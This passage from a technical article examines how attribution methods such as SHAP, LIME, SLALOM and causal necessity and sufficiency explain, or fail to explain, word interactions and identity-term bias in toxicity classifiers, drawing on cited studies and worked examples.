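The fit predicts −0.15, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.75 where A scores 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. Each prediction is off by 0.15, a quarter of the interaction. A's scores average 0.3, and their squared distances from that average sum to 0.50. The fit's squared errors sum to 0.09, so it explains 1 − 0.09/0.50 = 82% of the variance.

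The 18% of the variance that the surrogate model misses is the whole interaction, though many people would accept a model with that fit. The word weights, 0.5 and 0.4, are again the ones that B gets. They match the Shapley values because Shapley values, as Tsai and colleagues describe them, are the coefficients of an additive fit with particular weights on the masked copies, and with only two words, equal weights lead to the same coefficients. In a long post, where dozens of words each shift the score a little, an interaction between two of them could account for far less than 18% of the variance and still decide whether the platform removes the post.

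For A, the additive fit still labels all four versions correctly at a threshold of 0.5, since only the full sentence scores above it. But this depends on the constant of −0.15, which a heat map leaves out because it shows only the word weights.

### Probabilities and log odds

So far the scores have been probabilities. The RoBERTa model that Dhara and Sheth trained computes its probability *p* from the log odds, *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and an attribution can explain either number. Two words can interact in their effect on one of these numbers but not on the other.

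Suppose A and B score the fully masked sentence 0.003 instead of exactly 0. In A, adding "hate" then multiplies the odds of "toxic" by 83, adding the identity term multiplies them by 37, and adding both multiplies them by about 83 × 37. Multiplying odds means adding log odds, so A is almost perfectly additive in log odds, and two numbers describe all four of its scores. B, which was additive in probabilities, has an interaction of −3.2 in log odds.

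The labels don't depend on the scale. At a threshold of 0.35, A still flags only the full sentence and B still flags the bare mention. But the word scores are still similar, with Shapley values of 4.4 and 3.6 for A and 4.2 and 3.8 for B. Anyone who reports that a classifier computed an interaction should therefore name the scale, and preferably also report the label each word gets on its own.

### Why attention averages instead of adding

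Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers, the type of network behind BERT, RoBERTa and most large language models, can't add up their words as B does. An additive model, in their sense, gives each token a weight, which may depend on the token's position, and its log odds are a constant plus the sum of the weights.

The argument starts from a single attention layer. The layer turns each token into a vector *v*ⱼ, gives it a raw relevance score *s*ⱼ, and applies the softmax function to convert these scores into attention weights:

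*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ),  output = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ.

The weights always sum to 1, so the output is an average of the vectors. If a text consists of one word repeated *k* times, every copy has the same vector *v* and the same relevance score. Each copy therefore gets the weight 1/*k*, and the output is *k* × (1/*k*) × *v* = *v*. The rest of the network receives the same input for one copy as for ten, so it returns the same score. An additive model would add the word's weight again with each copy. The two models can give the same scores only if the additive model gives no weight to any word after the first position, so that the score is constant or depends on the first word alone.

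More layers don't help. After the first layer, the copies still have identical vectors that don't depend on the length of the text, so the same argument applies to every later layer.

For simplicity, the proof leaves out positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position in the text, and treats the classification token as an ordinary one. In a real BERT model, the classification token comes before the repeated words and differs from them. Its share of the attention shrinks as the number of words grows, so the average contains information about length. A later part of the network could in principle use that information to turn the average back into a sum.

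Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of realistic size can't undo the softmax in this way, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. This argument is less convincing than the proof, because a network that has learned a general rule doesn't have to store every text. In the simplest case, the rule would be to divide one number by another.

The experiments are therefore stronger evidence about real classifiers. Leemann and colleagues generated artificial reviews from a vocabulary of ten words, with labels based on a sum of word weights, and trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models with positional embeddings on them. They then tested the models on texts that repeated the word "perfect" an increasing number of times. The true log odds rise by 1.5 with each repetition, but the transformers' output stayed almost constant. Simple fully connected networks roughly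 matched the increase. Texts that only repeat one word were rare in the training data, which makes the test hard, but the simple networks faced the same difficulty.

A four-layer BERT model gave log odds of 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect". It gave −2.6 for "worst" and −2.5 for "worst worst". An additive model that reproduces these four numbers must give −2.6 for "worst perfect", because "perfect" adds nothing as the second word. The BERT model gave 0.0, close to the average of the two words' individual log odds.

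Averaging of this kind matters for toxicity classifiers too. A second insult in a post may add less than the first, and neutral words may dilute the effect of both. But averaging differs from the interaction between words that makes "I hate [IDENTITY]" hateful. A transformer could average the hostility of single words without connecting "hate" to its target, so the theorem doesn't show that any classifier computes that interaction.

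### SLALOM and its two scores per word

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate model that imitates the averaging, called SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model). Each token *t* gets a value *v*(*t*), the log odds it would produce alone, and an importance *s*(*t*), which determines its weight relative to the other tokens. SLALOM predicts a text's log odds by averaging the values, weighted by a softmax of the importances. In one movie review, the word "the" had a positive value but so little importance that almost any other word outweighed it.

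The surrogate can be fitted to the classifier's outputs on random pairs of words from the text, which is faster, or on copies of the text with up to five tokens removed, which is more precise. Leemann and colleagues tested the explanations by removing up to ten random tokens from reviews and using each explanation to predict how the classifier's output would change. The more precise version's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network one layer at a time. On the artificial reviews, SLALOM fitted the transformers better than either kind of additive model for all twelve combinations of model and depth. The gain was large for BERT but often modest for GPT-2.

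All the real texts in these tests were movie and restaurant reviews. Reviews usually contain several positive words, negative words or both, so averaging suits them much better than it suits "I hate [IDENTITY]". SLALOM's score for a two-word text lies between the scores of the two words on their own, so it can never be higher than both.

Other words in the text loosen this limit but don't remove it. Let *c* be the log odds of the rest of the text, *p* the log odds after adding only "hate", and *q* the log odds after adding only the identity term. If the two effects simply added up, the log odds with both would be *p* + *q* − *c*. The softmax formula makes SLALOM's prediction a weighted average of *p* + *q* − *c*, *p* and *q*, so when both words raise the score, the prediction can't exceed the additive one. If a classifier scores 0.003 without the two words, 0.01 with either one and 0.9 with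 both, SLALOM could predict at most about 0.03 for the full sentence.

SLALOM can describe words that weaken each other's effect, but not two words that are much more toxic together than their separate effects imply. Leemann and colleagues note that the method works on single tokens and doesn't cover the meaning of phrases or clauses.

### What an attribution promises

The case against attributions so far assumes that they should predict a classifier's scores on masked text. Leemann and colleagues read them this way, so removing a word with a score of 0.4 should lower the output by 0.4. LIME does fit a model to predict those scores, but a defender of Shapley values can reject the assumption. Shapley values divide up the score of a single text, and 0.5 for "hate" in A is a correct average of 0.2 and 0.8. Bordt and von Luxburg stress that Shapley values don't approximate the classifier on similar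 texts.

This defence depends on people reading the number as an average over orders, and the number misleads those who read it as a statement about the word. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that users misunderstand what Shapley values represent and what they can do with them. A moderator who sees 0.4 on the identity term will probably conclude that mentioning the group adds 0.4 to the score, but in A a mention alone scores 0.1.

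A stronger defence is that an additive description may be good enough for small changes to one text. If only one word is removed at a time, it can even be exact for any classifier and any text, because it can list how far each removal lowers the score. In A, removing "hate" lowers the score by 0.8 and removing the identity term lowers it by 0.7. In B, the drops are 0.5 and 0.4, so the lists distinguish the two. The drops in A sum to 1.5, although the sentence scores only 0.9, and the excess of 0.6 is the interaction. One score per word can therefore reveal an interaction if the method doesn't force the scores to add up to the sentence's total.

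If someone removes both words, the description predicts a score of 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6, but A's actual score is 0. The problem is worse in a long post. A bare mention of the group differs from the post by many words, so scores that are exact for removing one word are little help in predicting how the classifier would score that mention.

The theorem about transformers doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns exact agreement on all possible texts, while LIME is meant only to agree approximately on texts close to the one being explained. The measured errors are more relevant, but they show only that SLALOM predicts the effect of removing words better than additive methods do, not that additive methods are too inaccurate for a moderator's purposes. Shapley values work well for ranking words. When Leemann and colleagues deleted words in order of their scores and recorded how far the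 prediction fell, SHAP, the standard software for estimating Shapley values, did about as well as SLALOM on movie reviews and better on restaurant reviews.

Some classifiers may be nearly additive. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that Shapley values exactly recover an additive model, one without interactions, if masked features are replaced independently of the visible ones. On the tabular datasets they examined, such models were often not much less accurate than complicated ones, and one classifier with very strong interactions tended to be less accurate. Text is a different kind of data, but the result is a reason not to assume that a better toxicity classifier must have more interactions.

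### Impossibility results

A and B show that one attribution can fit two classifiers. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output on a baseline. It is linear if, for a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function.

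For such a method, Bilodeau and colleagues show how to construct a model that combines any chosen score for a feature with any chosen behaviour when that feature changes slightly. This is possible because a complete score also depends on how the model behaves at the baseline, far from the input. Changing the model there can give the feature any score without affecting the model's behaviour near the input. A feature can therefore have a positive score when the model's output falls as the feature rises, or a score of zero when the model reacts strongly to it. Someone who sees only the scores can't be sure of predicting the model's response to small changes better than by random guessing.

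This result applies to the worst case and doesn't transfer directly to words. It requires inputs that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, while under masking a word is either present or absent. It also requires a class of models rich enough to contain the constructed ones, which training may rarely produce. The two-word example is less extreme, since the Shapley values still determine the difference between the two single-word scores.

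Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained neural networks, on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions could be used to tell if an output would rise or fall with a feature, and if it was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. None of the data was text, so it is still unknown how often attributions for toxicity classifiers mislead in this way.

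They propose choosing a precise question and testing it directly on the model. This can take many queries. In their example, about 20,000 are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels of a watermark. For A and B, a single query would be enough to find out whether the classifier flags a bare mention of the group. The answer holds only for that wording, which is why Balkır and colleagues vary the rest of the text when they measure the effect of a word.

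*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable (the same across different models) and complete. If "hate" and an identity term usually appear together in the training data, two equally accurate classifiers may rely on different words, and a faithful ranking has to change with them. This problem would exist even without interactions between words.

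### SHAP and integrated gradients on the same comments

In their comparison on Civil Comments, Dhara and Sheth read too much into how attribution scores were distributed across words. They took the wide spread of their integrated-gradients scores as a sign of sensitivity to context, and the concentration of their Shapley scores as a sign of a focus on single words.

Neither inference is safe. Suppose A's score is 0.2*x* + 0.1*y* + 0.6*xy*, where *x* and *y* rise from 0 to 1 as "hate" and the identity term fade in. Integrated gradients follows the straight path on which *x* and *y* rise together. It gives "hate" 0.2 plus half of 0.6 and the identity term 0.1 plus the other half, so the scores are again 0.5 and 0.4. B's formula is 0.5*x* + 0.4*y*, which gives the same scores. Scores spread over many words could come from interactions that the method has divided among them or from many small,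 independent effects.

An attribution concentrated on one word is just as ambiguous. The classifier wrongly flagged a sarcastic comment that "Lady" Hillary "sure enjoys looking down on us poor, deplorable masses". If most of the attribution fell on "deplorable", that word might trigger the flag anywhere, or only next to "poor" and "masses". Masking the neighbouring words and checking whether "deplorable" still raises the classifier's score would help distinguish these cases, but Dhara and Sheth did not run this test.

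The two methods may also have differed because they measured different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution is free of assumptions, and that researchers should report what counts as an absent feature, what they compare the input with and which path they follow. These choices matter a great deal for text. If a method replaces "hate" in "I hate [IDENTITY]" with a neutral symbol, only a mention of the identity remains. If it fills the gap with likely words instead, some of the resulting sentences will read "I despise [IDENTITY]", so the average score without "hate" will be higher and "hate" will seem less important. Integrated gradients follows a path of vectors from the baseline to the real words, and most of those vectors don't correspond to any word.

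Dhara and Sheth don't specify which baseline or mask they used, so readers can't tell how much of the contrast comes from these choices and how much from the way the classifier processed the comments.

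## Identity terms: does the word count alone or only in context?

A classifier that flags any mention of a group especially harms the group's members, since they have the most reason to mention it. It hides their conversations about their own lives along with the abuse they receive. An attribution for "I hate [IDENTITY]" can't rule out this behavior, as the invented classifiers A and B showed.

Commercial services have had this fault. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to the moderation services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw in 2024. In one test set of 400 texts about Jews, half of them toxic and half harmless, Google's service flagged 385. The researchers also replaced the names of marginalised groups with those of dominant ones, such as white people, and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Every service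 gave terms for LGBTQIA+ people higher scores than their replacements. OpenAI's service showed the smallest differences overall.

The training data make this fault easy to learn. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing one of the study's neutral identity terms were labeled hate speech.

However, swapping one group for another can fail to reveal that a classifier wrongly flags texts about a group. Google's service wrongly flagged a great many texts about Muslims, yet replacing the identity term barely changed its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that related words such as "Islam" triggered the flags. The service may instead have reacted to religious groups in general. "Mormon", "hindu" and "christians" were among the words with the highest SHAP values in its wrongful flags, and a classifier that flags all religions alike gives a text the same score when one religion is swapped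 for another.

### Averaging over a word's neighbours

The simplest way to measure a word's effect is occlusion, which masks the word and records how far the score falls. For identity terms, it can make the wrong classifier look faulty. Masking the identity term in "I hate [IDENTITY]" lowers the score by 0.7 in classifier A, which needs both words to flag a text, but by only 0.4 in classifier B, which flags the identity term even on its own. By this measure, A depends more on the identity term, although B is the faulty one.

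Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, designed Sampling and Occlusion to measure what a phrase contributes independently of the words around it. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", the method removes the neighbouring words, here "is" and "interesting", and a language model fills the gaps with plausible alternatives. The classifier scores each new sentence with and without "very", and the average difference is the word's score. For a phrase *p* and *K* sampled versions *x*₁ to *x*ₖ of the text,

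φ(*p*) = (1/*K*) Σ [ *s*(*x*ₖ) − *s*(*x*ₖ without *p*) ],

where *s* is the classifier's score. Jin and colleagues usually drew 20 samples and replaced the ten words nearest to the phrase. Words further away stay as they were, so in a long post the result still depends on part of the original context.

Suppose the language model replaces "hate" with a neutral word in 19 of 20 samples and with an equally hostile word in the remaining one. The identity term then scores 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.13 in A and 0.4 in B, so the order is now right. But if half of the samples were hostile, the term would score 0.4 in A too, and the method could no longer distinguish the two classifiers. The result therefore depends on which words the language model tends to generate next to the name of a group, and Jin and colleagues trained theirs on the same texts as the classifier.

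In tests on film reviews, the method's scores for phrases in a BERT model had a correlation of 0.66 with people's ratings of the same phrases, compared with 0.41 for occlusion. This is evidence that the scores are plausible, meaning that they resemble human judgements of sentiment, but a faithful account of a flawed classifier would not always resemble those judgements.

### Training a classifier to rely less on identity terms

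Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used these scores to change a classifier during training. Their BERT model had mislabelled as hate speech a New York Times sentence that described ethnic hatred among Africans as "black against black". To find the words responsible for such errors, they trained a simple classifier on word counts and chose 25 identity terms, including "muslim", "gay", "women" and "white", from the words it weighted most heavily.

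Training normally adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a quantity *L*′, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Kennedy and colleagues added a penalty:

*L* = *L*′ + α Σ φ(*w*)²,

where the sum runs over the identity terms *w* in the text and φ(*w*) is the Sampling and Occlusion score. The model can lower the penalty by reacting less to an identity term in varied surroundings. The number α sets how much the penalty counts. To save time, they used only five samples and a five-word window during training, which still made each pass through the data about four times as long.

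Kennedy and colleagues trained on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a large far-right following, of which 2,027 were hateful. They used a separate set of 1,586 Gab posts to test whether the model could still find hate speech, and 12,500 New York Times articles containing the identity terms as a second test. They assumed that none of the articles were hateful apart from quotations, so accuracy on them is the share that the model left unflagged. In the table, precision is the share of flags that were correct, recall is the share of hateful posts that the model found, and F1 combines the two. All figures are percentages averaged over ten training runs.

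| Model trained on Gab | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| BERT, identity terms deleted | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| BERT, penalty on occlusion scores (α = 0.1) | 60.6 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| BERT, penalty on Sampling and Occlusion scores (α = 0.1) | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| BERT, penalty on Sampling and Occlusion scores (α = 1.0) | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

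The stronger penalty cut the share of news articles wrongly flagged from 22.2% to 9.9%, but lowered F1 on Gab by 1.2 points. The weaker penalty reduced wrongful flags by less and raised F1 by 1.6 points, though F1 varied by more than that between runs of the unpenalised model. Deleting the identity terms reduced wrongful flags almost as much as the stronger penalty, but recall was nine points lower. Kennedy and colleagues argue that the penalised model can still use an identity term together with its context, whereas deletion removes information about who is targeted.

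The gap in recall supports this, but it doesn't prove that the penalised model connects hostility with a target. The model may instead have learned to give more weight to hostile wording, whatever its target. The ranking of words by average score changed in that direction: "muslim" fell 1,855 places, while words such as "poisoned", "punished" and "infection" rose by hundreds or thousands. Judging by the precision and recall figures, wrongful flags on Gab rose from about 107 to about 143 of the 1,214 harmless posts. A model that relied more on hostile words and less on targets would make such errors. Kennedy and colleagues didn't test their model on abuse of unprotected targets, such as HateCheck's "You make me sick", which could have distinguished the two explanations.

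They repeated the experiment with sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The strong penalty raised accuracy on news articles from 92.3% to 95.4%, while F1 fell from 55.4 to 55.0.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran much of this work with the original code. On Gab, all but one of their scores were lower than the originals, but the weaker penalty still raised accuracy on the news from 70.5% to 74.6% and F1 from 60.1 to 64.2. They report no Gab result for the stronger penalty, so the rise to 90.1% remains unconfirmed. On Stormfront, their model with the stronger penalty reached 90.9% accuracy on the news, compared with 91.9% without a penalty. They count the Stormfront improvements as reproduced, but this one-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and they had time for only a few runs with the penalty. Their figures therefore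 show neither a gain nor a loss.

### How often a word undoes the label or brings it about

Balkır and colleagues replace the single score for each word with two. Let *f*(*c*) be the label that the classifier gives to a text *c* drawn at random from texts similar to the original. Let *y* be the original's label, here "hateful", and *y*′ the other label. For a word *w*,

causal necessity = P( *f*(*c* with *w* replaced) = *y*′ | *c* contains *w* and *f*(*c*) = *y* ),

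causal sufficiency = P( *f*(*c* with *w* inserted) = *y* | *c* lacks *w* and *f*(*c*) = *y*′ ).

A word's necessity is how often a flagged text is no longer flagged when the word is replaced. Its sufficiency is how often an unflagged text becomes flagged when the word is added. For a good hate-speech classifier, "women" in "I hate women" should have high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, and low sufficiency, because mentioning women is harmless.

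Necessity and sufficiency distinguish the two invented classifiers, although the identity term has a Shapley value of 0.4 in both. With a threshold of 0.35 and equal weight on the four versions of "I hate [IDENTITY]", the term has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.5 in A, and a necessity of 0.5 and a sufficiency of 1 in B. Its sufficiency in A is as high as 0.5 only because half of the texts it is inserted into already contain "hate". If most of those texts were neutral, its sufficiency would be close to 0.

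Balkır and colleagues therefore needed replacement text that was fluent but harmless. They fine-tuned an infilling model based on GPT-2 on 130,430 texts that annotators had labelled as neutral. To estimate the necessity of "women" in "I hate women", they masked random sets of words that included "women", and the model filled each gap with a phrase of up to seven tokens. The results included "I hate surprises", "I hate crying" and "This is a subreddit I hate." To estimate sufficiency, they kept "women" and replaced other words. A model trained on all kinds of text would often have put something hateful next to "women". A good classifier would have flagged the result, and the word would wrongly have looked sufficient. To save computation, they didn't check each time which label the surrounding text had before the change, so their estimates only approximate the definitions.

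They trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets known by their first authors: Founta and Davidson, which contain tweets, and Vidgen, which contains Reddit posts. For each dataset, one classifier learned to detect hate speech and the other any kind of abuse. Balkır and colleagues calculated the scores on 120 openly hateful HateCheck texts about women or Muslims. They then checked how often each classifier flagged neutral or friendly mentions of the same groups, using 45 texts per group. These are the results for "Muslims":

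| Training data and label | SHAP | Causal necessity | Causal sufficiency | Harmless mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, abuse | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Founta, hate | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

The first two rows are a real counterpart to the invented pair. The two abuse classifiers have similar SHAP values for "Muslims", 0.39 and 0.37, but one wrongly flags 35 of the 45 harmless texts and the other flags 10. An auditor who saw only the SHAP values would conclude that the classifiers treat the word alike. Their causal sufficiency scores, 0.82 and 0.41, differ clearly. SHAP also errs the other way. The two Founta classifiers have very different SHAP values, 0.39 and 0.84, but flag equally many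 harmless mentions. LIME did worse still, giving "Muslims" an average score of about zero in the Davidson hate classifier, which flags 78% of the harmless mentions.

Within a single classifier, one identity term can count alone while another counts only in context. In the Founta hate classifier, "women" and "Muslims" both have high necessity (0.82 and 0.89), but sufficiency is only 0.29 for "women", compared with 0.81 for "Muslims". The classifier flagged 2% of the harmless texts about women and 78% of those about Muslims. It had apparently learned to look for "women" in combination with other words, whereas "Muslims" was usually enough by itself.

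SHAP is still somewhat informative here. Across all twelve combinations of classifier and group, its published averages have a correlation of about 0.76 with the share of harmless mentions flagged, compared with about 0.95 for causal sufficiency. Sufficiency's stronger result is less surprising than it looks, because sufficiency is measured by putting the identity term into mostly harmless text, which is nearly what the HateCheck texts do. An auditor can use it to run this kind of test on any word of any flagged post, without writing test sentences by hand.

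Low necessity points to a different error, flagging text that abuses an individual or an object. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity values for both groups. It flagged 72% of the texts that abuse an individual and 37% of those that abuse an object, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest necessity values and flagged almost none of either. For an abuse classifier, flagging abuse of an individual, such as "You make me sick", is arguably correct, so only the flagged texts about objects are clear mistakes.

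The evidence is limited to two groups, short template sentences, and one training run per classifier. It also depends on the infilling model, whose output Balkır and colleagues describe as mixed in quality and worse when there were more gaps to fill. They repeated the calculation with mask symbols instead of generated phrases, although such inputs differ from the classifiers' training text. The sufficiency of "Muslims" in the two abuse classifiers stayed at 0.82 and 0.41, so the central comparison doesn't depend on the infilling. Necessity fell from 0.65 to 0.36 in one classifier and from 0.83 to 0.52 in the other. High necessity with low sufficiency means that "women" needs other words to trigger the flag, but neither score identifies those words, so finding them takes further tests.

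### Can attributions detect and reduce bias?

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, reach a more favourable conclusion about attributions. They tested 16 variants of common attribution methods on BERT, RoBERTa and three small language models, which they prompted to classify comments as toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, they replaced the identity terms with those of other groups and measured how much the probability of the predicted label changed, which they call the prediction's individual unfairness. They then checked whether this unfairness was larger when an attribution gave an identity term a high score.

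Attribution scores often correlated with individual unfairness, but the strength of the correlation varied greatly by method. For comments about race, the correlation for occlusion was 0.62 in BERT and 0.27 in the language model Qwen3-4B. For KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, it was only 0.21 and 0.02. The best method for Qwen3-4B reached 0.32 using the size of the gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in a token's vector. Wang and colleagues conclude that attributions can detect biased predictions effectively. That seems fair for occlusion on BERT but generous for Qwen3-4B, where even the best method leaves most of the variation unexplained.

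This finding is compatible with SHAP's failure to separate the two abuse classifiers, because the studies measured different things. Individual unfairness compares one group with another, so a classifier that flagged every mention of Muslims, Christians and Jews with the same confidence would have an unfairness of zero, even though each identity term would be enough for a flag. A classifier that reacted to "Muslims" only next to a hostile word, and never reacted to "Christians", would be unfair on hateful sentences but would never flag a harmless mention. High occlusion scores can show that a prediction depends on the identity term, but not whether the term alone would have been enough.

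Balkır and colleagues also compared different classifiers, whereas this detection test compared predictions from a single classifier. Wang and colleagues tried to pick the fairest of several models by the average score each attribution method gave to identity terms, but no method was reliable. Measuring unfairness directly, by swapping the groups in a few hundred validation comments, worked better and usually required fewer resources. It ranked the candidate language models perfectly.

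Wang and colleagues' training experiments broadly support Kennedy and colleagues. Penalising attributions on identity terms often reduced differences between groups with little loss of accuracy, though seldom on every measure. For example, a penalty on integrated gradients reduced the difference between the shares of toxic comments about Black and white people that BERT missed from 8.9 to 2.1 points. The gap in overall accuracy rose from 1.6 to 3.3 points, even though they chose the strength of the penalty separately for each measure. Training on extra copies of comments with the groups swapped reduced individual unfairness for race from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but increased the gap in missed toxic comments from 10.0 to 18.5.

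A penalty can also make the explanation method it uses less reliable. After Wang and colleagues trained BERT to put less attention on identity terms, attention became much worse at detecting the bias that remained. Occlusion and most methods based on the size of gradients still worked. Kennedy and colleagues used Sampling and Occlusion both to train their model and to show that identity terms had lost importance, so the fall of "muslim" in the ranking is weak evidence by itself. The test on news articles is better evidence because it counts wrongful flags and doesn't involve an explanation.

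In a small study, annotators saw explanations of 48 predictions and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with individual unfairness when the explanations showed the absolute size of occlusion scores, and 0.25 with KernelSHAP. The gradient-based method they found easiest to interpret was one of the least informative, with a correlation of 0.12.

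Wang and colleagues also prompted Qwen3-4B, after each of 4,000 predictions, to report whether stereotypes about race had influenced its answer. It output "yes" 86 times. In those cases, swapping the group named in the comment changed the probability by less than 0.1 points on average, compared with 2.6 points in the others. The gradient scores of the identity terms predicted these changes far better. The average change was 5.0 points in the half of the predictions with the highest scores and 0.1 points in the other half. Some of that contrast may only reflect the model's confidence, since a probability very close to 0 or 1 hardly changes whichever group the comment names.

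## How faithfulness is tested, and where the tests fail

Checking whether a classifier flags harmless mentions of a group can only reveal a fault that someone has already thought of. The usual tests of faithfulness work for any post and need no human labels. They remove the words an explanation marks as important, rerun the classifier and measure how far its score falls. But they reveal little about how those words jointly affect the score, and their results depend on how the classifier responds to text with words missing.

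### Comprehensiveness and rationale sufficiency

The two standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Let *x* be a post, *r* a rationale for it, and *m* the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicted for the whole post. Then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*),

rationale sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone).

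Comprehensiveness is high if the classifier loses confidence when the named words are removed. Rationale sufficiency is low if the classifier stays confident when given only the named words, so lower is better, despite the measure's name. For example, Classifier B adds 0.5 for "hate" and 0.4 for the identity term, so it gives "I hate [IDENTITY]" a score of 0.9. If the rationale is "hate", comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and rationale sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Either measure is negative if the classifier is more confident about the altered text than about the original.

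These formulas apply only to rationales, so an attribution must first be converted into one. DeYoung and colleagues keep the highest-scoring tokens, as many as annotators marked on average in the same dataset. Because any such cut-off is arbitrary, they also propose a version that removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averages the results. This works better for the long documents in their benchmark than for short posts. In a nine-word post, 1%, 5% and 10% each come to less than one word, so rounding determines what the test removes.

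No fixed comprehensiveness score counts as good, so each method is compared with a random ranking of the tokens. For a classifier of film reviews, swept comprehensiveness was 0.19 for LIME, 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random rankings. But attention matched the words marked by annotators more closely than LIME did, so the more plausible explanation was the less faithful one by this test.

A cut-off also discards the sizes of the scores. Two attributions with the same top two words get the same result, even if one weights those words equally and the other puts nearly all the weight on one of them. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, replace removal with partial erasure. For a token with attribution *a*, scaled between 0 and 1, the soft version of comprehensiveness sets each entry of the token's vector to zero with probability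 *a*, and the soft version of rationale sufficiency does so with probability 1 − *a*. A word with a score of 0.8 loses about 80% of its vector in the first test and about 20% in the second.

To compare the versions, they counted how often each test scored a real attribution above a random one for the same text. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 53% of cases, compared with 39% for the original version, and soft rationale sufficiency did so in 46%, compared with 35%. The improvement is clear, but random guessing would reach 50% if there were no ties. Either the tests are weak or many of the attributions were little better than random, and this comparison can't show which because it assumes that the attributions are good.

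The choice between the original and soft versions of sufficiency can also change how a model ranks. Of ten models that Muscato and colleagues trained on HateXplain, the one whose rationales scored worst on the original version scored best on the soft version.

### When both words are needed and when either is enough

Two more invented classifiers each score a post containing two relevant words. The first gives 0.9 only if both words are present, as a good hate-speech classifier might for "hate" and an identity term. The second gives 0.9 if at least one is present, as a toxicity classifier might for two insults. Both give 0 when neither word is visible.

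| Rationale | Measure | Both words needed | Either word enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| one word | comprehensiveness | 0.9 | 0 |
| one word | rationale sufficiency | 0.9 | 0 |
| both words | comprehensiveness | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| both words | rationale sufficiency | 0 | 0 |

A rationale with one word gets a perfect score on one measure and the worst possible score on the other, and which measure it does well on depends on the classifier. A rationale with both words gets perfect scores for both classifiers, so someone who sees only that rationale and its scores can't tell whether the classifier flags the post only when both words are present or when either one is. The difference matters to a user who wants to edit the post, because deleting one word clears it only if the classifier requires both.

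For a one-word rationale, the interaction between that word and the rest of the post can still be recovered from the two measures. It equals their sum minus the fall in score from the full post to the blank one. The result is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9 where both words are needed, 0 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 where either is enough, and 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0 for classifier B. But researchers usually report the measures as separate grades for an explanation, averaged over many posts. And once a rationale contains both words, the interaction is entirely inside it, where neither measure can detect it.

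Sweeping the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the test uses one word, then both, and averages the results. For a classifier that needs both words, comprehensiveness is 0.9 and rationale sufficiency is 0.45. For one where either word is enough, they are 0.45 and 0. No ranking of words could have improved either classifier's scores, so the difference reflects how the classifiers combine words, not how good the explanations are. A classifier that requires hostility together with a target will therefore tend to have worse rationale sufficiency than one that reacts to any single insult, even if both explanations are as good as a ranking can be.

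### A removal test on Portuguese comments

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese* (Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva, 2026) shows how much the results of a deletion test depend on the number of words removed. The study used 7,000 Instagram comments, half of them offensive. The researchers trained two classifiers, a random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees and use the words in a comment but not their order. They then deleted the words listed in an explanation and measured how far the classifiers' F1 fell from its original 0.79. In their example, deleting "repulsive" from "They are repulsive human beings" changes the label to "not offensive".

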